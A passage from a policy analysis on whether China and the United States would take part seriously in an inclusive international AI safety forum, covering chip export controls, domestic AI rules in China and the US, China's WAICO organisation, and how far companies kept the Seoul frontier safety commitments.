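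A summit cannot oblige countries to use a method that doesn't exist, but it could support work on finding one. Singer described three proposals that Western and Chinese scientists had already agreed on. They wanted governments to prepare jointly for emergencies, to stop developers from building models above certain risk levels unless they could show the models were safe, and to fund independent research into verifying such claims. Singer thought these proposals were unlikely to improve China's military abilities or reveal what Western models could do. But he warned Britain to examine any technical exchange on safety carefully, because some could make Chinese AI more capable.

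### Accidents that spread across borders

Suppose a company's AI agent makes a faulty change to software used by banks in forty countries. The company has to stop the agent and tell its customers, its government has to warn other governments, and the banks need working backups. Such an accident differs from loss of control because people can still switch the agent off, although the damage may already have spread.

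This risk is mostly additive. A country with good backups suffers less whatever other countries do, and other developers can learn from each accident report. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders discussed sharing incident reports at their June 2026 meeting in France. Such an arrangement would be useful even without China, but more useful with it, because China is a large producer and user of AI.

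The strongest reason to count AI accidents among the risks that need China's cooperation is early warning. If an accident starts in a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials may be the only ones who know, and openness in Europe cannot replace a warning from them. Air Street Press's worry about Chinese secrecy applies here. Other countries would need that warning if an accident spread unnoticed for a week, though not if it was obvious at once because it crashed the banks.

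Of the four risks, accidents are the best suited to a summit, because governments could agree on what counts as a serious accident, how quickly to report it and whom to call without revealing how a model works. The United States and China already plan to tell each other about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but that arrangement is private, so nobody in India or Brazil would be informed.

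### Cutting safety work to keep up

A developer that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to one that spends three weeks. If every developer fears this, all of them may test less than they would like. Governments can have the same fear about losing national power. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that America could not pause work on AI because China would not pause, according to *美财长警告：中国AI领先将令美防御失效* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik.

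The few leading AI companies have to act, along with the few governments that could set rules for them. Poleg shows in *Old/New* that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the most advanced models in a database of notable models. This is a weakest-link problem because the pressure on a careful company comes from its least careful close rival.

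People disagree about whether Chinese companies are close enough rivals to put competitive pressure on American ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This suggests that American companies face commercial pressure mainly from one another, and that Washington could relieve much of it with domestic rules. The political pressure does come from China, as Bessent's remark shows, and American companies can cite it when they oppose such rules.

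Summits are not well suited to this risk. A promise to test more carefully does little good if nobody can check it, and a rival that breaks the promise gains from everyone else's restraint. Participants could still agree on the same minimum tests for everyone, so that no company would fall behind by running them. Checking compliance would require inspectors or technical monitoring, which a two-day meeting cannot provide.

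### The case for relying on an American lead

All of this assumes that China will be able to build the most dangerous systems soon after the United States can. The main objection to premise (1) is that the United States and its allies can prevent this by controlling the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and American companies design the best chips for this. If China can't get enough of them, its companies will stay behind, and American developers will discover each new danger first. They can then fix the software flaws, warn the hospitals and improve their control methods before a Chinese model reaches the same level.

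This would turn several weakest-link problems into best-shot ones, with the United States providing the protection. It is more practical than any summit because it requires neither a promise from Beijing nor a way to verify one. It would also ease the race, since a country with a secure lead can use some of that time for testing.

China is unlikely to close the gap in AI computing power with its own chips for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

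Chinese state media are more hopeful. *GT Economic Investigates* (Li 2026), a Global Times article, describes a new cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards in Zhengzhou that could serve 5 to 10 per cent of the country's demand for AI output. The number of cards is a poor guide to their speed, which is where China is weakest.

The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues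 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the export requirement if they file reports, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the data-centre requirement.

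The rule is partly a safety measure. According to its text, foreign powers could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links the rule to growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. British ministers cited much the same dangers as reasons for inviting China.

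Bessent has argued several times, on political grounds, for keeping America's lead in AI. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that China was willing to talk about AI only because America was ahead, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*, 2026). On 20 November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

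### Why a lead may not be enough

Chip controls cannot stop a published model from crossing a border. If China's best open-weight models are several months behind, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed American model will be available to anyone with suitable computers several months later, unless the Chinese developer holds it back. At the pace the UN panel describes, what AI agents can do doubles once or twice in that time. The delay is useful for repairing software, although a repair protects only those who install it. It is less useful against biological weapons, because a new vaccine can take longer to develop and distribute.

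The United States could threaten the developers instead. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that in July Bessent raised the possibility of such sanctions. They might discourage a company that hopes to sell abroad, but they would not affect copies of its models already online.

America's lead can also shrink because Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of closed American ones, a practice called distillation. Distillation, which Bessent himself complained about to Congress, lets them gain some of an American model's abilities without the computing power used to create it. In *No Red Flags*, an industry analysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China despite the controls. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump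 administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that many lawmakers thought the rules were full of loopholes even before the November changes.

Washington has not tried to cut China off completely, either. It still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the best. A Federal Register rule from early 2026 caps a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they want to build their own supply.

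The American lead over China has grown in computing but, by at least one measure, narrowed in models. The November rule may widen the lead in both, but it is too recent to judge. Even a growing lead would not show that China's models were safe to publish, because the risk depends on what a model can do rather than on how far it trails the newest American one.

Finally, excluding China may speed up the race. A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips has a reason to build its own industry faster and less reason to slow down for safety. It can also retaliate. 观察者网 reported that China restricted exports to ten American organisations, including two major rare-earth companies, on 22 June. Ruberry (2026) writes in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

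This reply is weaker than the one about open weights. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and nobody can observe how hard it would have raced without the controls. The evidence about the American side is better. Bessent has said that the United States cannot pause, even though a secure lead is supposed to give it time for caution. If the leader always uses its advantage to go faster, the lead may not protect people from American models, even if it protects them from Chinese ones.

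A government can also restrict chips and still invite China to a forum. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, and according to Bessent they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The chip controls may reduce how often the United States needs China's help, but they do little about the open-weight models that Chinese companies have yet to publish, and premise (1) holds for those models.

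## Whether China and the United States would take part seriously

Premise (2) is that China and the United States would do more at a forum than attend it. Nobody can observe a government's sincerity, and speeches are poor evidence of it because they are easy to make. Domestic policy is better evidence. A government that makes its own companies do something expensive, or something outsiders can check, probably wants more from a summit than publicity. Another sign is whether it stays in forums run by others, who write the agenda and the first draft.

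Both tests can mislead, because a government may regulate AI strictly for reasons that have little to do with safety, and it may go to a meeting mainly to gain influence there. But using them means judging China and the United States by the same standard.

Domestic steps also differ in how strongly they show that a country is serious. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of AI risk management, treats companies' signing of safety commitments and their public reports on progress as separate indicators. One of its scales reserves the top tier for places with records of actual intervention. Places in the tier below have arrangements that have led to the suspension, withdrawal or restriction of a system. By this standard, stopping a model is much stronger evidence than signing a commitment.

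### China's rules and institutions

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, issued by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes them as the country's first comprehensive regulation of generative AI services for the public. Companies must also label AI-generated content and report incidents. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades leading developers, these duties make Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

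The government added another duty on 2 April 2026. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects in advance, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

The best-known Chinese text on the subject, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is only guidance. A national standards committee, TC260, and China's computer emergency response team published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications and those to society as a whole, and suggests measures against each. Yoshua Bengio's international team of scientists highlighted the revised version in their 2026 report, according to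 China Daily, a state newspaper.

A change to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 also did less than its title might suggest. The new article commits the government to improving ethics guidelines, strengthening the monitoring and evaluation of AI risks, and supporting AI research with data and computing power. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will do to support and promote cybersecurity. It is therefore unlikely to impose new duties on companies.

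The duty to report incidents is the most useful of these measures for a forum. The Chinese government already requires the kind of report that other countries would want to see, so it could share the serious ones without building a new system. The 2023 rules do less about the risk from open-weight models, where China's cooperation matters most. They cover services offered to the public in China, but a published model can do harm wherever someone runs it.

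Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it and presented it as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Other Chinese bodies also test models. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute with government ties, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two of them high risk. It is mildly encouraging that a state-linked institute published bad results about Chinese companies, but a rating protects people only if someone then makes the company fix the model.

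Seventeen Chinese companies have endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

China's leaders have talked about losing control of AI for at least two years. Singer noted in 2024 that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent it. In January 2025, one of the country's seven most senior officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. That July, Li said AI should remain "under human control", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. Xi Jinping made the same point to other leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

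The Chinese Communist Party's guidance to its own members is better evidence of how seriously it takes AI safety than speeches to audiences that included foreigners. The party's main policy decision of 2024 called for a body to oversee AI safety and linked the subject to national security. A study guide to the decision, edited by Xi and three senior advisers, repeated the link. The party had little reason to put this in a manual for its own officials if it only wanted to impress foreigners.

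### The sceptical reading of China's record

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, discusses Liz Truss's 2023 objection that China treats AI as a means of state control. Basu adds that China wants the rest of the world's rules to resemble its own. On this reading, a long list of Chinese rules shows how closely the party wants to manage what people read, but is little evidence of whether it fears an uncontrollable model.

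The objection is right that the rules on content should not count as evidence of concern about safety. But censorship explains the rest of the record less well, because a government does not need ethics committees in research institutes to censor a chatbot. Censorship also does not explain a white paper described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The white paper appears to be the first policy document released directly by the central government that warns about AI combined with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses.

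Even the white paper's warning about AI and chemical weapons may have been made for reasons other than safety. The paper does not mention dangers from AI in its sections on nuclear weapons, biological weapons or hacking. Concordia AI suggests that it may have singled out chemicals to draw attention to China's leading role in a workshop on AI and chemical safety at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Concordia AI adds that Chinese government bodies have mentioned the nuclear and biological dangers elsewhere.

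Basu also thinks that China's diplomacy is mainly about influence. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia lead a group of 80 countries and UN entities that promotes AI training and infrastructure for poorer states. In its July 2025 action plan, China called the UN the "main channel" for global rules on AI. Basu thinks this is because Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN.

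If that is true, China's presence at the UN passes the second test too easily. The AI summits are better evidence, because Britain, South Korea, France and India set the agendas and China still came every time, even to Seoul, where the hosts had left it out of the leaders' session. A government can also seek influence and take a subject seriously. Every government at a summit wants the text to suit it, and one that did not care about the result would not negotiate.

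The most troubling evidence concerns open-weight models. In July 2026 Xi urged the world to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, sees a strategy to make Chinese open-weight models the global default, especially in poorer countries. She makes this argument in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

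A government with that strategy would give up a significant benefit by holding back a dangerous model, so doing it would be convincing evidence that the government was serious. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (trick into answering requests they should refuse) than comparable Western ones.

Chinese companies' promises are also hard to check. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained in 2025 that developers across the industry still lacked independent oversight, measurable danger thresholds and clear rules for when to act on them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, received a failing grade in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). So did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. The grades are a reason to doubt companies' promises everywhere, not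 only in China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own forum. Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed to coordinate their policies and standards. Tanner and colleagues note that Xi promoted the idea that autumn at the APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

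The founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 11 other Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* reports that no Western country signed. Representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

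WAICO had 38 members by mid-August (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Neither the United States nor the EU is a member, so WAICO is not an inclusive forum.

Unlike the summits, WAICO is a standing organisation. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China. Any state can apparently join, and the council can admit others as observers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With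 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

The agreement promises little on safety. It aims to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's summary also mentions a general promise to reduce risks and promote trustworthy AI, but the three priorities it lists for the organisation are training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and support for the UN. Xi's main offer at the launch was 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Blablová observes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as giving AI to states that lack it. She thinks it could still make AI safer if it encouraged its members to test models more rigorously.

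People disagree about whether China wants WAICO to replace the forums it shares with the West. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of work on an alternative to existing rules. Michael Caster, of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, thinks WAICO could matter without replacing anything, because its members could get used to China's approach in Shanghai and then promote it in more influential forums. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions before UN meetings.

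WAICO could also be China's insurance in case other countries exclude it from their forums. China has reason to want such insurance, since Britain kept it out of the talks on model testing in 2023 and the United States restricts its access to chips. Stanciuc reports that in August 2026 American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese and the American camps. At least one country, Kazakhstan, already belongs to both. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, in June and became a founding member of WAICO in July.

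The timing supports the idea of a hedge. China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months after it proposed WAICO, so it was still using another forum while planning its own organisation. In July 2026, a week before the signing in Shanghai, the Chinese institute that had tested the coding models used a UN agency's summit in Geneva to invite organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI. WAICO also seems badly suited to replacing the summits for discussing safety, because most of the leading developers are in the United States, which is not a member.

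No AI summit has taken place since WAICO's founding, so the evidence is incomplete. If China sends a junior official to the Geneva summit in June 2027, or asks the other participants to leave safety to WAICO, the case for a replacement will look much stronger.

WAICO's emphasis on sovereignty could be a bigger obstacle to a shared forum than the organisation itself. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asked countries that supply AI abroad to respect other states' sovereignty. A Chinese position paper from July 2026 goes further, claiming that every country has the right to choose how it develops AI. A government that takes this literally can refuse any outside check on its companies. American officials make a similar demand in different terms.

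### American statements and American attendance

Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted governments to put pro-growth policies ahead of safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Later that year Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI".

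The American delegation went to New Delhi in February 2026 partly to sell American technology. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips to models. Basu contrasts this with China's emphasis on development and notes that the US government's AI Action Plan treats international bodies mainly as places to counter Chinese influence.

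The same month, the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. This vote is harder to defend than the speeches. The panel makes no rules, and its co-chairs declined even to recommend policies, so opposition to centralised control does not fully explain the vote. A government that wanted to negotiate about risks would have some use for an agreed account of them, even if it disliked the UN.

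President Trump repeated the objection to regulation at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told the other leaders that "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed, and would not allow, regulation that would "control and stifle" it.

News reports differ on an important word, whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, has the same wording. But Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), a Russian report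 citing CBS News, says he opposed "globalist" regulation, as does *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) from Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency.

If the word was "globalist", Trump was attacking international rules and leaving room for American ones. If it was "robust", he was attacking strict rules of any kind and might accept weak international ones. Either way, he would reject a binding treaty on AI safety. Neither word rules out a meeting where governments compare test results or warn each other about accidents, since that does not regulate anyone.

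Some American conduct is more encouraging than these speeches. The United States has sent officials to every AI summit, and it endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year after refusing to endorse the one in Paris because of its wording. The endorsement is modest evidence that it would take part seriously, since a government determined to wreck the summits could have refused again or not attended.

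The United States has done less in other forums. It took part only at working level in the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, where Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The administration had also left several international groups early that year, including the Freedom Online Coalition, whose members promote human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Its departure from the Freedom Online Coalition shows that its impatience with forums is not only about China.

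### Steps the American government has taken at home

The American government has better access to frontier models than its speeches suggest. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. These companies build many of the world's most capable systems, so the Center's staff could tell a forum things that few other officials know.

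On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A classified process decides which models the order covers. The order is explicitly voluntary and disclaims any licensing scheme. Tanner and colleagues add that it doesn't mention testing directly and that it gives the leading roles to the Treasury and two security agencies. The Center's parent agency has only an advisory role.

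Ten days later the government acted far more forcefully when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. This costly, public step meets the standard of actual intervention better than anything in the Chinese record described above.

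The withdrawal is weaker evidence of interest in a forum, because the government acted alone and used a tool designed to control foreigners' access to technology. Blablová thinks that episodes like this make China look to other countries like the more predictable partner. The withdrawal still shows that a White House that dislikes regulation will restrict an American company when it sees a threat to national security. Anyone hoping to interest Washington in a shared forum would do better to talk about biological weapons and hacking than about global governance.

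Even a willing government may struggle to send delegates who can both answer questions about testing and make commitments, and a delegate who can't do both will add little to a negotiation. No American institution is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about them, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Nine departments and agencies each have some of the necessary skills or powers. In China, responsibility is similarly spread across at least eight bodies, from the internet regulator to the army.

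### The European Union's position

The EU's commitment is less in doubt because the EU already has a binding AI Act and has endorsed the main text at every summit. At the UN dialogue, its representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible, independent scientific account of AI and warned against a race to the bottom.

But the EU has also become more cautious about regulating. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the rules on transparency took effect on 2 August. At the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen talked about innovation and open-source technology. The EU also joined Pax Silica in June 2026, so China may not see it as a neutral go-between. Europe has few frontier developers, so it can offer a forum rules and expertise but cannot make up for a lack of interest in Washington or Beijing.

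### Conduct that would show either power to be serious

On this evidence, premise (2) is partly true. China has the better record of staying in forums it does not run, and it has binding rules at home, though many of them also serve censorship. The United States has closer access to the most dangerous models and has shown it will stop one, but it is hostile to anything resembling international regulation. Both would probably take part seriously in talks about accidents or terrorist misuse, where they can cooperate without letting foreigners supervise their companies. Neither seems ready to accept outside inspection, so a forum that depended on it would fail for now.

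Future conduct could change this assessment. China's most convincing step would be to stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that fails a test for biological danger, and to announce that it had done so. This would be convincing because China would lose some of the influence that open models bring, and foreign experts could confirm that the model had not been released. The 17 companies that signed safety commitments could also regularly publish what they have done to meet them, in enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes.

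The US government could start by publishing the methods its testers use, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and inviting other governments to try them. It could also require testing before release for the few most capable models. American companies would object, but the rule would give American diplomats a stronger case for asking China to test its own models.

The clearest sign that either government was taking the forum seriously would be if it told the others about a major accident at one of its own companies before journalists found out. It would be accepting embarrassment to make other people safer. The seniority and expertise of the delegations in Geneva, and their willingness to discuss particular tests, will be easier to observe. A government that asks for another year of talks about principles while its companies release more capable models is probably stalling.

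## Whether summits change what governments and companies do

No text from an AI summit binds anyone, so if these meetings change conduct, as premise (3) claims, they must do it indirectly.

The simplest way a summit can change what governments do is by setting a deadline. Officials can argue for a year about whether to create a body that tests AI models, but if the prime minister has to announce something at a summit in November, they must decide before then. Summits can also give governments the same evidence about a danger. Ministers who accept that evidence may still want different policies, but they have less reason to spend the meeting arguing about whether the danger exists. Public promises can influence governments and companies too, provided they are specific enough for outsiders to check, because whoever breaks one will have to explain why. Finally, officials who have met their counterparts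 know whom to call when something goes wrong.

Governments also save up decisions to announce at summits, which makes the meetings look more effective than they are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as a "hook" for such announcements and cites the American executive order on AI that came out just before Bletchley. Such an order takes a long time to draft, so the summit probably influenced its date more than its contents. The same doubt applies to every result credited to the summits, and the case for an inclusive forum also depends on China's presence having made some difference.

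### The first AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley. Gina Raimondo used the summit to announce the American institute, which became part of the national standards agency, according to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023). Velasco and colleagues count the institutes among the summits' early achievements, but their memo drew on a workshop with summit organisers, who were unlikely to understate the results.

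Both governments were already working on AI safety before the summit. Britain had researchers studying frontier models, who presented their early work there. The White House had collected voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records. Britain would probably have founded its institute anyway. It is less clear whether the United States would have done the same, because the two governments showed signs of competing to lead on AI rules, and Raimondo may have wanted an announcement to match Britain's. If so, the summit deadline had an effect because of rivalry between allies, which had nothing to do with China.

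The companies were slow to open their models for testing. Four major developers had agreed to do so at Bletchley, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's institute access before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. American testers have since reached their own agreements with five large developers. This testing is probably the most valuable result of Bletchley. Allied governments arranged it, mostly with American companies, and China was absent when they planned it.

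China's clearest response to the summits is the safety association it announced around the time of the Paris meeting. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes it as covering several testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai. The centres could have carried on without a common name, but foreign institutes needed a Chinese counterpart to talk to, and China would have had less reason to provide one if it had been shut out of the meetings.

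Working contact between governments is the hardest effect of summits to check because most of it is private. British and Chinese officials have held two dialogues on AI since Bletchley, and a network links several governments' AI institutes. But this doesn't show that Chinese officials would respond to British or American officials in an emergency.

### The companies' promises at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of whether public promises work, because anyone can check whether a company has published what it promised to. Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, and four joined later. The UK Government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Three of the twenty signatories are Chinese. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, signed at the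 start, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before release, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also promised to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold. If they could not bring the risk back below it, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They agreed to publish all this in a safety framework, and governments expected them to present their frameworks in Paris.

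By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped invent such frameworks. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the rest.

| Status | Companies (American unless marked) |
|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere (Canada), G42 (UAE), Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver (South Korea), Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
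| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung (South Korea) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI (China), Inflection, MiniMax (China), Mistral (France), Technology Innovation Institute (UAE), Zhipu (China) |

A 60 per cent success rate is respectable for a voluntary promise, but the Seoul summit doesn't deserve credit for all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had inspired the Seoul commitments.

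The other nine companies published their frameworks after the summit. Some would have copied the leaders anyway, and by late 2025 they also had legal reasons to publish. The Seoul summit probably led several companies to publish sooner and a few to write frameworks they otherwise would not have, though nobody can say which.

Some of the published frameworks also lacked elements central to the companies' commitments. METR found that three of the twelve, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, did not define capability thresholds, and that four, from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, did not set conditions for halting development.

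Companies have since weakened some of their firmest promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

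Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support having the option to slow down or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. This can be read as an excuse, since it lets each company wait for the others. It is also an argument for including China in the forum, because a forum limited to allies could not meet that condition.

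The American companies' earlier promises to the White House are a useful comparison because they involved neither a summit nor China. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept those promises. The six in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41 per cent. The association had published technical guidance to help its members comply, but its members are also among the richest AI companies, so the guidance may explain only part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that follow-up after a promise matters at least as much as the ceremony where a company makes it, and the summit series has no staff to provide that follow-up.

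The Seoul commitments may have had their largest effect on legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for similar documents, and Velasco and colleagues say it built on the summit commitments. A rule is easier to pass when the companies it covers have already publicly agreed to do what it requires, though legislators could have borrowed the idea of a framework directly from Anthropic.

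### Chinese companies and the Seoul commitments

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, and Zhipu still had not by June 2026. Neither had Mistral, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticize Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. A company that does this has little reason to fear embarrassment for not keeping a pledge announced by Britain and South Korea.

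Chinese companies have made similar promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them signed commitments that mirror those from Seoul, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cited in METR's list. The signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed a revised text in July 2025, which also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons.

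The Chinese pledges seem to have been influenced by the Seoul summit, since they came seven months later and resemble the ones made there. But engineers everywhere may have been reaching the same conclusions about testing. Either way, outsiders can see few results. A Concordia AI survey cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not released its findings.

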